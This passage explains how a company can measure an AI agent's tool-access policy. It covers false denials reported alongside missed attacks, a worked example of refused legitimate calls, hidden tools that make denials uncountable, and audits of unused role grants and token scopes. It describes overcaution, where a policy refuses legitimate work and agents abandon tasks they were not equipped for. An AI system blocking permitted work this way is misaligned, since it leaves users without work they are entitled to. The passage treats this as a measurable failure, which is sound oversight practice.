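Surapani and colleagues emphasise false denials because studies almost always leave them out. A system that refuses everything stops every attack but makes the agent useless. The company should therefore report false denials and missed calls together, measured on the same kind of work.

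Suppose a support worker's agent makes 4,000 calls in a month and the policy refuses 40 of them. The support lead reviews the refused calls and finds that 10 were legitimate. If all 3,960 calls that ran were also legitimate, the false denial rate is 10 ÷ 3,970, or about 0.25%. Even at this low rate, a quarter of the refusals were mistakes, and those 10 calls may all come from the same important task.

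Hidden tools make this figure look better than it should. An agent usually does not call a tool it never receives, so the log contains no refusal to count. To find these cases, the support lead should also review a sample of tasks that the agent abandoned or said it could not do.

Unused grants are easier to find. The administrator can compare the tools each role may call with the tools its members used, and the scopes on each token with the operations in the service's log. A tool that nobody has used for 90 days is a candidate for removal, but its owner should decide, because some work happens only once a year. If the company removes the tool from the host but leaves the matching scope on the token, it should still count that scope as an unused grant.
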